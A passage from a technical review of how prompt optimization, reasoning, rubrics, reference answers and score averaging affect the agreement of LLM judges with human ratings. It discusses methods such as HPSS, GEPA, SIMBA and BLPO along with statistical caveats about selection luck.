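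| Scale | 1–100 | 1–100 | 1–50 | 1–10 |
| Scored examples | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Criteria | Written by people | Written by the judge | None | None |
| Reference answer | None | None | Written while rating | Written beforehand |
| Chain-of-thought | None | None | Before the score | After the score |
| Evaluation steps | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Item-specific questions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Correlation in the search half | 0.366 → 0.437 | 0.458 → 0.617 | 0.169 → 0.381 | 0.520 → 0.651 |

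All four prompts use a finer scale than the original but have little else in common. The best prompt for SFRES even uses the reference option that did worst on average. There are too few labels to separate similar prompts, so these results don't show that judging informativeness requires reasoning and judging complexity doesn't. For example, the same MT-Bench prompt gave Qwen a correlation of 0.520 on the coherence of Topical-Chat replies in the search half and 0.394 in the test half. With 180 replies in each half, a gap that large can arise by chance, and so can a prompt's lead over the next best ones.

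### Prompts that a model rewrites

HPSS can only combine options that someone has listed. GEPA, a general-purpose optimizer from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, has a language model write new instructions after looking at mistakes. Applied to a judge, it would work like this:

1. Split the labeled texts into a feedback set and a selection set.
2. Take a prompt from the pool, run the judge on a few texts from the feedback set, and collect its reasoning, its scores and the human scores.
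3. Show these to a model and ask it to work out what in the prompt led to the errors and to rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few texts. If it does better than the old one, test it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Suppose the judge gives a polite reply a 4, but people gave it a 2 because it never answers the customer's question. The model revising the prompt might add a rule that such replies score at most 2. It can do this more reliably if the raters also wrote down their reasons, because GEPA can use those as feedback. Some other methods have to infer the reasons from the scores.

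GEPA finds the prompt that scores best on each text in the selection set. The more texts a prompt scores best on, the more likely GEPA is to build on it. If prompt A scores 1, 1 and 0.25 on three texts and prompt B scores 0.75, 0.75 and 1, GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time, although B has the higher average. A may contain a useful rule that B lacks, and a search that kept only B would lose that rule.

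SIMBA looks for texts on which the judge is inconsistent. It is part of DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs from language-model calls. By default, it takes 32 labeled texts and runs the judge on each six times, using various prompts from its pool. It sorts the texts by the gap between the best and worst attempts. Starting with the largest gaps, it makes up to seven new prompts, adding to each either a successful attempt as an example or a rule that a model writes after reviewing the attempts. It tests the new prompts on the same 32 texts and adds them to the pool. After eight rounds, it runs the original prompt and some of the round winners on all the labeled texts and returns the best one.

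A large gap means the judge can score the text correctly, so SIMBA has a good attempt to learn from. But SIMBA may neglect consistent errors. If a judge gives every rambling summary a 4 where people give a 2, all six attempts may be equally wrong, leaving no gap and putting the text at the bottom of the list.

GEPA and SIMBA need a score for each text, but a correlation can only be computed over a group of texts. A developer would therefore have to reward something like exact agreement or a small error. Much of the optimization may then go toward correcting the judge's harshness or leniency, even if the developer only needs a ranking. HPSS maximizes Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order, so its search doesn't penalize a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

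Agrawal and colleagues report large gains from GEPA on tasks such as question answering and math, but they did not test it on judges. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) included it among five prompting techniques for 18 judges on 20 datasets. A judge passed if its rating could replace one human rating per text without noticeably lowering the agreement among the ratings. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and in 95 with the best technique for each judge. Some of that rise is probably luck from picking the best of five, and the comparison gives little evidence about GEPA in particular.

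MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects, uses SIMBA by default to fit a judge to human feedback. It requires at least 10 labeled outputs, but 10 are too few to tell whether the fitting worked, because a single verdict changes the measured accuracy by 10 percentage points.

### Choosing examples

An optimizer can also leave the instructions unchanged and search for the best set of scored examples to put in the prompt. There are about 658,000 ways to pick 5 examples from 40, so it can't try them all. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to search.

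Simulated annealing adds, removes or swaps one example at a time. It keeps any change that helps and sometimes keeps one that hurts, to avoid getting stuck with a set that no single change can improve. Under the usual rule, it accepts a drop of size $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature that it gradually lowers. It would accept a drop of 0.02 in correlation 37% of the time when $T$ is 0.02, but only 2% of the time when $T$ is 0.005. The alternative, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides the sets tried so far into better and worse ones, models each group, and looks for new sets that resemble the better group. MIPROv2, another DSPy optimizer, searches over instructions and examples together and uses a model of past results to choose what to try next.

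The best examples to include in a judge's prompt may differ from text to text. Mei, Chen and Mao (2025), in *PangulR Technical Report for NTCIR-18 AEOLLM Task*, measured how close a judge's score came to the human score when its prompt contained a given example. They used the results to train a retrieval model that picks helpful examples for each new text. The judge's prompt included four examples per text, with one high-scoring and one low-scoring example from this model and another such pair from a model that looks for similar content.

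Mei and colleagues' entry had the best overall results in a shared task on dialogue, summaries, expanded texts and answers to questions. Its Spearman correlation was 0.498, against 0.434 for another entry, KNUIR. But the entry also rewrote the prompt based on scoring errors and used more than one language model, and Mei and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) changed only the examples in the judge prompt. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the output of ChatInvent, an AI agent that AstraZeneca's chemists use to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts graded ChatInvent's output on 30 questions for completeness, relevancy, clarity and whether the agent stayed within its intended role. Granqvist and colleagues used 20 questions for tuning and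 10 for testing. The final prompt contained eight examples with the experts' grades.

Mean agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.800 to 0.862, where an exact match counts as 1 and a miss by one step on the three-step scale counts as 0.5. The test has only 40 grades (10 questions and four qualities), so the improvement equals correcting five one-step misses. Some test questions may also closely resemble the tuning questions, because all 30 came from a pool of 100 made up of 20 questions in five phrasings each. The examples did little to fix the judge's main fault, grading completeness too strictly, which it did on seven of the 30 questions before tuning and five afterwards.

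### Judging images

The methods that learn from errors are harder to use when the judge rates images, because the model that rewrites the prompt has to look at many mistakes at once, and current models reason less well as the number of images in the prompt grows. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the rewriting model text descriptions of the images, while the judge still sees the images themselves.

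An ordinary description may leave out the very thing that people noticed. If raters find a picture unnatural because a hand has six fingers, "a woman holding a cup in a café" is no help in improving the judge's prompt. So the method, BLPO, optimizes two prompts. The outer level improves the judge's prompt $p$, and the inner level improves the prompt $q$ that tells a model how to describe the images. A description prompt is good if it leads to a better judge prompt:

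$$\text{score}(q;p)=\text{error with }p-\text{error with }p',$$

where $p'$ is the judge prompt that the rewriting model produces after reading descriptions written under $q$. Within each outer round, BLPO tries several description prompts, showing the model that proposes them the earlier attempts and their scores. It then uses the best one to update the judge's prompt.

Pan and colleagues tested BLPO on three judge models and four datasets in which humans labeled whether an image is safe (UnsafeBench), how natural it looks (AGIN) or how well it matches a text (SeeTRUE and ImageReward). The table shows exact agreement with the labels, averaged over the three judges. TextGrad and APO rewrite a prompt based on its errors.

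| Dataset | Original prompt | TextGrad | OPRO | APO with images | BLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 67% | 76% | 76% | 72% | 85% |
| AGIN | 20% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 27% |
| SeeTRUE | 75% | 77% | 77% | 76% | 80% |
| ImageReward | 25% | 28% | 31% | 30% | 35% |

BLPO had the highest average on three of the four datasets. Its large lead on UnsafeBench comes almost entirely from one judge, Llama 4 Maverick, which reached 90% with BLPO and 76% with the next-best method. For the other two judges the lead was 1 percentage point, or about one image out of 110.

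The gains over the original prompts are hard to interpret because those prompts were a sentence or two long, such as "Is this ad image safe or unsafe?", and any reasonable rubric might have improved on them. The optimized prompt for naturalness, for example, describes all seven points of the scale and caps the score at 3 if flaws are widespread. Agreement on naturalness was still poor. The AGIN test set has 20 images at each of five scores, so a judge that always answered 3 would reach 20% agreement, the same as the original prompt.

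The clearest evidence for the two-level design comes from a test with Llama 4 Scout in which Pan and colleagues kept the description prompt fixed as a general request to describe the image in detail. On three of the four datasets, the resulting judge prompts did worse than the original ones, with 18% against 21% on AGIN, 73% against 75% on SeeTRUE and 23% against 29% on ImageReward. With optimized descriptions, the figures were 28%, 77% and 36%.

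## Do optimized prompts keep their gains on new data and new judges?

When an optimizer selects a prompt, part of that prompt's lead is usually luck, and that part disappears when the judge scores new texts, even of the same kind. The lead may shrink further when the mix of texts or the judge model changes.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose twenty prompts are equally good, so that each would correlate with human ratings at 0.50 on an unlimited supply of texts. On 50 labeled texts, some will do better than 0.50 and some worse. To work out how far ahead the best will appear, one can convert each correlation $r$ to Fisher's z, whose error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of texts $n$:

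$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

A correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Fisher z of 0.549, and the standard error with 50 texts is 0.146. The largest of 20 independent normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt's expected z is $0.549+1.87\times0.146=0.822$, which converts to a correlation of about 0.68. With 800 texts, the standard error is 0.035, and the best prompt appears to reach 0.55.

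In a real search the inflation is smaller, because all the prompts are scored on the same texts. If the 50 texts happen to be easy to judge, every prompt scores higher, but this shared luck doesn't affect which one comes first. If the errors of any two prompts correlate at $c$, only a fraction $\sqrt{1-c}$ of the standard error contributes to the inflation. With $c=0.75$, the best of the twenty appears to reach 0.60 on 50 texts and 0.52 on 800.

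Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement, for a search on a fresh set of labels, as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured gains, $\kappa$ is the 1.87 from above (for 20 candidates), and $h^2$ is the share of the variation in measured gains that reflects real differences. In the example $h^2$ is 0 and the whole lead is luck. If $h^2$ were 0.5, half of the lead would survive on new texts.

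Searches that accept one revision at a time can also accept a harmful one by chance. Suppose a revision lowers the true correlation by 0.02 and the test has a standard error of 0.02. The revision will pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to raise the correlation by 0.01 on average.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a prompt's score is inflated when the same questions are used to pick it and score it. They used multiple-choice exam questions in math and law, not judging tasks. They tuned prompts for eleven open models, scored the surviving prompts on a pool of questions, and compared the best score with a nearly equal-weighted average over all the surviving prompts. The best score was higher by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and the tuner, but some of that gap exists because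 the winner really was better than average. They also picked a winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten splits. This is a fairer reference, and the best score exceeds it by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The remedy is to keep some labels out of the prompt search. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the separate set keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate. This differs from the usual reason in machine learning, because the bias arises even if the model has memorized nothing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) applies the same rule to studies that use a judge alongside human ratings. It recommends tuning the judge on other data and, if the judge does badly, improving it and checking it again on a held-out set, never on the study's own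 items.

### How many labels are enough?

Smaller gains take more test texts to detect. If two prompts' errors correlate at 0.75, a rise in agreement from 0.50 to 0.60 is twice its standard error with about 100 test texts. A rise to 0.55 needs about 420 texts to reach the same threshold, and a rise to 0.53 needs about 1,200. Many of the gains from rewritten criteria were around 0.03, so a test on a few hundred texts can easily miss a gain of that size or show one that isn't real.

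Large gains need fewer labels. Wen and colleagues' method, HPSS, searches over eight prompt settings. When they cut its labels to 10% of each dataset (roughly 100 texts), the resulting prompts did only slightly worse and still beat hand-written ones. Those texts were used only for the search, so a developer would need other labeled texts to confirm the result.

*LLM-Rubric* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method, a small model trained to calibrate a judge's output to human ratings. Performance was reasonable with 20% of the 741 training dialogues (about 150) and leveled off somewhere between 80% and 100%. AutoMetrics, which weights several judges, leveled off at about 80 examples.

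These numbers don't establish a general minimum, since the methods learn different things from the labels. The methods also have to share the available labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats judge panel design as a tradeoff, since each added judge may bring information but also uses up labels needed for fitting and validation. Someone who uses 180 of 200 labels on the search will have a well-tuned prompt but only 20 labels left to test it, too few for a reliable estimate of its quality.

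### Moving a prompt to another dataset

Wen and colleagues took prompts that HPSS had found for a Qwen2.5-14B judge on one dataset and used them with the same judge on another. The table compares Spearman correlations for the MT-Bench prompt, the transferred prompt, and the prompt HPSS found on the target dataset.

| Criterion | Found on → used on | MT-Bench prompt | Transferred prompt | Prompt found on the target |
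|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | SummEval → HANNA | 0.459 | 0.516 | 0.538 |
| Coherence | HANNA → SummEval | 0.449 | 0.505 | 0.559 |
| Relevance | SummEval → HANNA | 0.447 | 0.484 | 0.586 |
| Relevance | HANNA → SummEval | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.542 |
| Engagingness | Topical-Chat → HANNA | 0.430 | 0.518 | 0.545 |
| Engagingness | HANNA → Topical-Chat | 0.635 | 0.737 | 0.760 |
| Naturalness | Topical-Chat → SFRES | 0.311 | 0.411 | 0.444 |
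| Naturalness | SFRES → Topical-Chat | 0.497 | 0.566 | 0.635 |

The transferred prompts beat the MT-Bench prompt every time and kept about two-thirds of the average gain (0.077 of 0.116). This is encouraging because stories and news summaries have little in common. The gain shrank more when the criterion also changed. Each transferred prompt was a combination of settings, such as the rating scale and the order of the prompt's parts. A rubric written from one dataset's labels is more specific and may transfer less well.

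### Moving a prompt to another judge

Changing the judge looks riskier. In *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation*, Leiter and Eger (2024) combined three general prompt forms, 24 wordings of the task and 10 score formats into 720 prompts. They ran them all on seven open models that rated translations and summaries. They then tested nine of the best prompts on new data, including summaries in several languages and translations between language pairs absent from the search, such as English–Spanish and Hebrew–English.

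The best prompts, meaning the top 2% for each model, differed sharply between models. For Llama-3-70B, 90% of them used verbal labels instead of numbers (one format offered "catastrophic", "indifferent" or "marvelous"), compared with 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2-13B. Instructions to reason step by step appeared in 86% of the best prompts for Tower, a model built for multilingual work, but in less than 10% for four of the other models.

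These preferences were fairly stable on new data. For translation, the share of top prompts that used each general form changed by less than 12% between the original data and a later year's. Task wording was less stable, and some wordings common among the best prompts on one dataset were rare on another. A developer who changes datasets can probably keep the score format if the judge stays the same, but should test it again if the judge changes.

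A model's "preference" for certain formats may partly reflect which formats it could complete. Each answer was limited to 180 tokens, which is tight for reasoning, and 12.7% of the answers in the main search contained no usable score. Leiter and Eger replaced each missing score with the average of the prompt's other scores.

They also compared ways of predicting which formats and wordings would do well in a new setting. Rankings of formats were more stable when based on the median correlation across all prompts using a format than when based on the best correlation, as one would expect if luck inflates the best. Their main results still report each model's best prompt, even on the new data, so those results don't show how much of one prompt's gain remains when the judge changes.

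### When the mix of conversations changes

A judge in regular use keeps receiving new texts, and Kleinkop and colleagues built PromptOps to retune its prompt as human feedback comes in. They tested it on FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each run gave the judge 500 turns from these conversations in sequence and updated the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the feedback received by then. They used GPT-5.4-nano and an open Gemma 4 model as judges and measured mean absolute error.

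The starting prompt, taken from a G-Eval implementation, was not strong. Its model-written steps included scoring each reply "relative to the others", although the judge saw only one. Some of the early improvement may have come from fixing this obvious fault.

Kleinkop and colleagues first compared 23 configurations, made from GEPA, SIMBA, two searches for scored examples, and a rubric optimizer. In the rubric optimizer, a stronger model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one, and the program keeps whichever of these or the current rubric does best on a small batch of labels. A configuration was on the error-token frontier if no other had both a lower error and a lower token count. Only two configurations, both versions of the rubric optimizer, were on the frontier for both judges. For Gemma, the largest SIMBA configuration used 26.3 million tokens without improving on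 a smaller one that used 18.7 million.

They then abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after turn 214. The table shows the median reduction in error for one type of stream, compared with the unchanged starting prompt. A negative figure means the optimized prompt did worse.

| Judge and optimizer | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
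| GPT, rubric (medium) | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT, SIMBA then rubric | 57.9% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 34.0% |
| GPT, GEPA then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT, examples only | 10.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| Gemma, rubric (large) | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

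Before the shift, the medium rubric optimizer cut GPT's error by 58.0% compared with the untouched prompt. Just after the shift, the error was 12.1% higher than with the untouched prompt, but by the end it was 24.9% lower. At the shift, the error with the optimized prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.66 of a point. The untouched prompt's error, calculated from these figures, fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, so the new conversations happened to suit that prompt. This fits a rubric with a correction for a bias on one part of the scale that remained after the bias had gone. Kleinkop and colleagues say the drop in performance is consistent with specialization to earlier feedback, but they don't claim to have shown that overfitting caused it.

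The same optimizer did much worse on another type of stream. Compared with the untouched prompt, GPT's error was 77.7% higher just after the shift, 106.4% higher after the next update, and 35.8% lower at the end.

The way PromptOps chooses prompts probably delayed the recovery. By default, each update tests its candidate prompts on the feedback that the previous update learned from. The first update after the shift therefore chose among thirteen rubrics using turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. The medium version compared them on just 16 of those turns, and with so few labels, selection error alone could be large.

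Updating prompts as soon as errors rose worked better than updating them on a fixed schedule. When a high average error over the last 20 ratings triggered each update, the medium rubric optimizer's overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the schedule. GEPA's overall error was 0.49 with triggered updates and 0.59 with scheduled ones, though another table gives 0.55 for what seem to be the same scheduled runs.

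The evidence for choosing between optimizers is limited to one benchmark and two judges, with three repetitions of each condition. The feedback was also immediate and complete, whereas a real shop might get a rating for one conversation in a hundred, days later, and that rating might reflect the customer's anger about the delivery rather than the quality of the conversation.

### Why optimizers help when they do

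An optimizer can improve a prompt while learning little from the individual labels, which would make its gains fragile in this way. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied methods in the style of TextGrad, in which a model criticizes an answer, works out how to change the prompt, and rewrites it. The name "textual gradient" likens this criticism to the gradient a training algorithm uses to adjust a network's weights. If the comparison held, optimizing with wrong labels should ruin the resulting prompt.

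The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. Replacing the correct answers with wrong ones during optimization did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three. Removing the answers altogether reduced accuracy only on the logic puzzles, and only when the program adopted each new prompt without testing it. Ten passes over the same 30 questions produced no sign of overfitting, and optimizing a prompt on consistently wrong answers did not lead the model to give those answers.

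Melcer and colleagues argue that the optimizer mostly improves the answer's format and adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep within the length limit. Asking a model to improve the prompt without any data helped on the science and arithmetic questions, although optimization with feedback did better on arithmetic.

One successful prompt for the logic puzzles contained a false rule. The puzzles ask whether certain characters are telling the truth, and sometimes the right answer is "unknown". During optimization, a model acting as critic wrongly treated one such puzzle as having a definite answer, and the revised prompt then stated that these puzzles always have one. Accuracy rose because "unknown" is seldom correct and the model answering the puzzles had been using it too often. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking.

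Testing rewrites on labeled questions and keeping the best clearly helped on these puzzles when each step produced five rewrites, but not when it produced one. The gain seems to have come from having more chances to find a good prompt, rather than from rejecting bad ones. But many of the tests of this selection step had only five runs per condition and could have missed sizable effects.

None of these tasks involved judging. A model can often solve a logic puzzle without the label, but it can't deduce that a particular group of raters gives a 2 to any reply that ignores the question, so labels may matter more for judges. Prevalence hacking would also be easy for a judge. If 80% of replies in the labeled set have a score of 5, an instruction to give a 5 unless something is badly wrong will reduce the error but fail once worse replies become common. A simple check would be to rerun the optimizer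 with the human scores shuffled among the texts and see how much of the gain on held-out texts remains.

### A judge that stopped agreeing with readers

The judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) agreed well with people on one set of stories and poorly on a newer one. For the newer set, seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from the same premise. One story came from a model trained to reason (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a counterpart without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The reasoning models' stories won 55.2% of the students' votes, but the judge chose them in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%).

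The judge scored stories one at a time. It used DSPy to rate each story from 1 to 5 for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and the story with the higher average won. The prompts gave the judge personas with different analytical viewpoints and 5, 7 or 10 human-rated stories, which a clustering algorithm had picked as representative. The researchers tried six configurations based on two Llama models and Qwen3.5-397B, and one of the six used chain-of-thought. For each criterion, they kept the configuration that agreed best with human ratings.

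On an older set of 97 stories, this combination had a Spearman correlation of 0.644 with human ratings. The paper calls this figure likely optimistic because the same 80% of the stories were used both to choose the configurations and to score the result. The combination beat the average configuration by 0.07, but under the earlier assumption about correlated errors, picking the best of six on about 78 stories would add roughly 0.05 by luck.

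All five configurations in use strongly favored the reasoning models, so selection error can't explain the later failure. The stories had changed since the older set, which mixed stories by people with stories by 2023 models, many of them weak. A judge could do well on that set by telling good writing from bad. In the new pairs, both stories came from strong models, and the readers hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070).

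The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the first figure counts pairs and the second counts individual votes. If GPT-5's stories were all slightly better, a consistent judge would choose nearly every one, while readers with different tastes might give them 60% of the votes, which is about what they gave. This doesn't explain the result for DeepSeek R1, because the judge chose its stories in 95% of pairs while readers gave them 42.9% of the votes.

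Chain-of-thought reduced the judge's preference for the reasoning models. With ten examples and no chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.578 on the old stories and favored the reasoning models in 90.2% of its ratings of the new pairs, counting a tie as half. With chain-of-thought, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.561, but the share fell to 77.7%, closer to the readers' 58.0% across the same criteria. Much of that change came from ties, especially on authenticity, where the judge using chain-of-thought gave both stories the same score in 52 of the 60 pairs.

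## How do these gains compare with those from references, rubrics, averaging and a better model?

Besides asking for reasoning or searching for a better prompt, a developer can raise a judge's agreement with people by showing it a reference answer, describing what each score means, averaging several scores or switching to a better model. These options are hard to compare across papers because each paper starts from a different prompt and dataset. Three studies each vary several choices within one experiment. In all three, asking for more reasoning changed the results less than changing the rest of the prompt or the model.

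### Removing the criteria or the reference answer

Yamauchi and colleagues started with a full prompt and removed parts of it. The full prompt contains a reference answer that deserves a 5, a general criterion, and a description of each score from 1 to 5. They used BIGGENBench, a set of responses to nine kinds of task, including instruction following, reasoning and tool use. The table shows correlations between human scores and the average of the judge's five sampled scores for each response.

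| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o, score only | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | Llama-3.1-70B, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.346 |

For GPT-4o with the full prompt and chain-of-thought, removing the criteria lowered the correlation by 0.075 and removing the reference lowered it by 0.028. Using one greedy score instead of the average of five lowered it by 0.031, and replacing GPT-4o with Llama lowered it by 0.025. Removing the chain-of-thought lowered it by only 0.002.

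These effects depend on what else is in the prompt. Removing both the criteria and the reference lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human raters by 0.179, much more than the combined drop from removing each alone, so each seems to partly make up for the other's absence. The choice of model also mattered more without them, as GPT-4o's lead over Llama grew from 0.025 with the full prompt to 0.141 with neither part.

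Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.065 when the prompt included neither a reference nor criteria and by 0.021 when it included only a reference, but made almost no difference when it included criteria. Reasoning may help a judge work out what a good response needs, which detailed criteria already describe. This could also partly explain why chain-of-thought had so little average effect in JUDGE-BENCH, where most judges received the same instructions as the human raters.

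The criteria in BIGGENBench are unusually informative because people wrote them for each task item. A general rubric applied to every response would probably help less. But descriptions of the middle scores seem to add little. The correlation was highest when the prompt described only scores 1 and 5, although describing all five did almost as well.

Yamauchi and colleagues also had a judge score the same response five times and measured the consistency of its scores as alpha. On EvalBiasBench, which contains both correct answers and misleading ones, removing the reference lowered the score-only judge's alpha from 0.855 to 0.647, while the alpha with chain-of-thought stayed at 0.869. Reasoning made the scores more repeatable, but Yamauchi and colleagues report no correlation with human scores on that dataset. On BIGGENBench without criteria, chain-of-thought raised the alpha from 0.818 to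 0.909 but raised the correlation with human scores by only 0.021.

### Averaging several scores

Averaging five scores beat a single greedy score in all 12 combinations of judge and prompt that Yamauchi and colleagues tested, by 0.020 to 0.073. It also beat the median and the majority vote every time. The gain tended to be larger when the five scores varied more. It was largest for Llama without criteria or a reference, which was the least consistent judge.

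*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports a much larger gain from averaging, though part of it comes from the scoring rule. Lail and Markham used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four responses to a query and must give the correct one the highest score. Thinking was off, but the judge wrote a short explanation before each score. They also tried adding one sentence about the category, such as telling the judge to check that the mathematical reasoning is valid.

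| Judge and method | Accuracy | Cost relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, added sentence | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight, added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight, added sentence | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average of eight, added sentence | 85.8% | 1.3 |

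This test counts a tie as an error, which favors averaging. GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of examples with one whole-number score per response, but on only 4.5% with the average of eight. If every tie were between the correct response and one other, and counted as half right, the gain from averaging would shrink from 9.8 points to about 2. Some ties presumably involved only wrong responses, so the real improvement in ranking is probably between those two figures.

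Even so, averaging is useful to someone who has to pick one response. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores. Smaller models gained more, 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. As a result, a cheap judge run eight times was far more accurate than an expensive one run once. RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, so these results don't show how much averaging would raise agreement with people's opinions.

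### Thinking and rubrics when grading AI agents

In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Verma, Saha and colleagues tested judges on plans written by AI agents. An agent receives a request and a list of software tools, then writes which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments. The judge scores the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: choice of tools, argument names, order of calls and coverage of the request. In one condition, the judge also sees a correct plan.

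Agreement here means agreement with a program, not with people. The program compares the plan with the correct one using fixed rules and produces its own four scores. If $p_m$ is the program's score on criterion $m$ and $j_m$ is the judge's, agreement on one plan is

$$100\times\Big(1-\tfrac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}|p_m-j_m|\Big).$$

One request asks whether a purchase looks unusual. The correct plan checks its timing, then its amount, and combines the two results. An agent checked the amount first, which makes no practical difference. The judge QwQ-32B gave the order full marks, but the program gave it 0.33 because only the third call was in the expected position. Both gave full marks on the other criteria, so agreement was 83.3%, although many people would side with the judge.

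Turning on thinking raised QwQ-32B's agreement by an average of 0.11 points when it was given the correct plan, and made no difference on average when it wasn't. The largest change across 24 comparisons was 0.3 points. The effect may be small because comparing two lists of tool calls takes little reasoning, or because QwQ-32B was built to reason every time and continued to do so with the setting off.

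Some of the plans also left little room for improvement. A judge that gave every plan full marks would agree with the program as often as the agent was right, which was 84.5% of the time for hard requests handled by Llama-3.3-70B. When QwQ-32B wasn't shown the correct plan, it agreed with the program 84.4% of the time, both with and without thinking.

A structured rubric had a much larger effect, raising agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt for a Qwen3-32B judge grading Llama-3.3-70B's plans. But the rubric also described how the program works and included three rules that the free-form prompt lacked: the judge should ignore the values of arguments, prefer full marks unless something was clearly wrong, and treat the program as the ground truth.

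The instruction to prefer full marks probably accounts for some of the gain, because Llama-3.3-70B's plans usually deserved them. When QwQ-32B graded plans by SmolLM3-3B, a much weaker model, the rubric raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones, where the plans earned only 65.5% of the marks. In a separate test on hard requests, where the judge wasn't given the correct plan, Verma and colleagues changed the default score from 1 to 0.5. Agreement rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and by 1 point or less for the three strongest agents' plans.

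Showing the correct plan raised QwQ-32B's agreement with the program by 3.5 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues think GPT-5.4 and Gemini relied too heavily on the reference. However, Gemini agreed with the program about as much when given a reference from a different request, so it may have reacted to the presence of a reference more than to its content.

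A small human check suggests how much the results depend on the program's rules. One person per plan reviewed the program's scores on 120 hard requests and accepted 92.7% of the scores, though seeing them first may have made the reviewers more likely to agree. When Verma and colleagues replaced the disputed scores with the reviewers' own, QwQ-32B fell from first to third among six judges, and its agreement dropped from 82.9% to 74.3%. They did not repeat the thinking and rubric comparisons with human scores, so those results may not carry over to agreement with people.

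### Prompt detail and reasoning effort in ten recent models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) uses human ratings for two of its three tasks. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. Each sentence's label is the average of 10 human ratings for sentiment or 15 for toxicity. The shortest prompt names the quality and the scale. The longest describes every point on the scale and adds scoring principles, a procedure and more examples with human scores.

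On sentiment, the judges' alpha with the human ratings was 0.963 or 0.964 with every prompt. On toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest, and the average error fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a 7-point scale. Examples presumably help more with toxicity because raters differ about where mild rudeness becomes toxic, whereas models can already identify a positive sentence much as most people would.

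Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute much of the toxicity gain to a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges with short prompts scored sentences too high. That scale explains much of the change in bias (the average difference between the judges' scores and people's) but less of the change in error on individual sentences. Changing the length of the prompt shifted that error by an average of 0.12 with all four scales and 0.10 without the −3 to 3 scale.

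They conclude that model choice matters most, but for ratings, this depends on the measure. The table shows the average change in points on the 7-point scale when only one choice varies.

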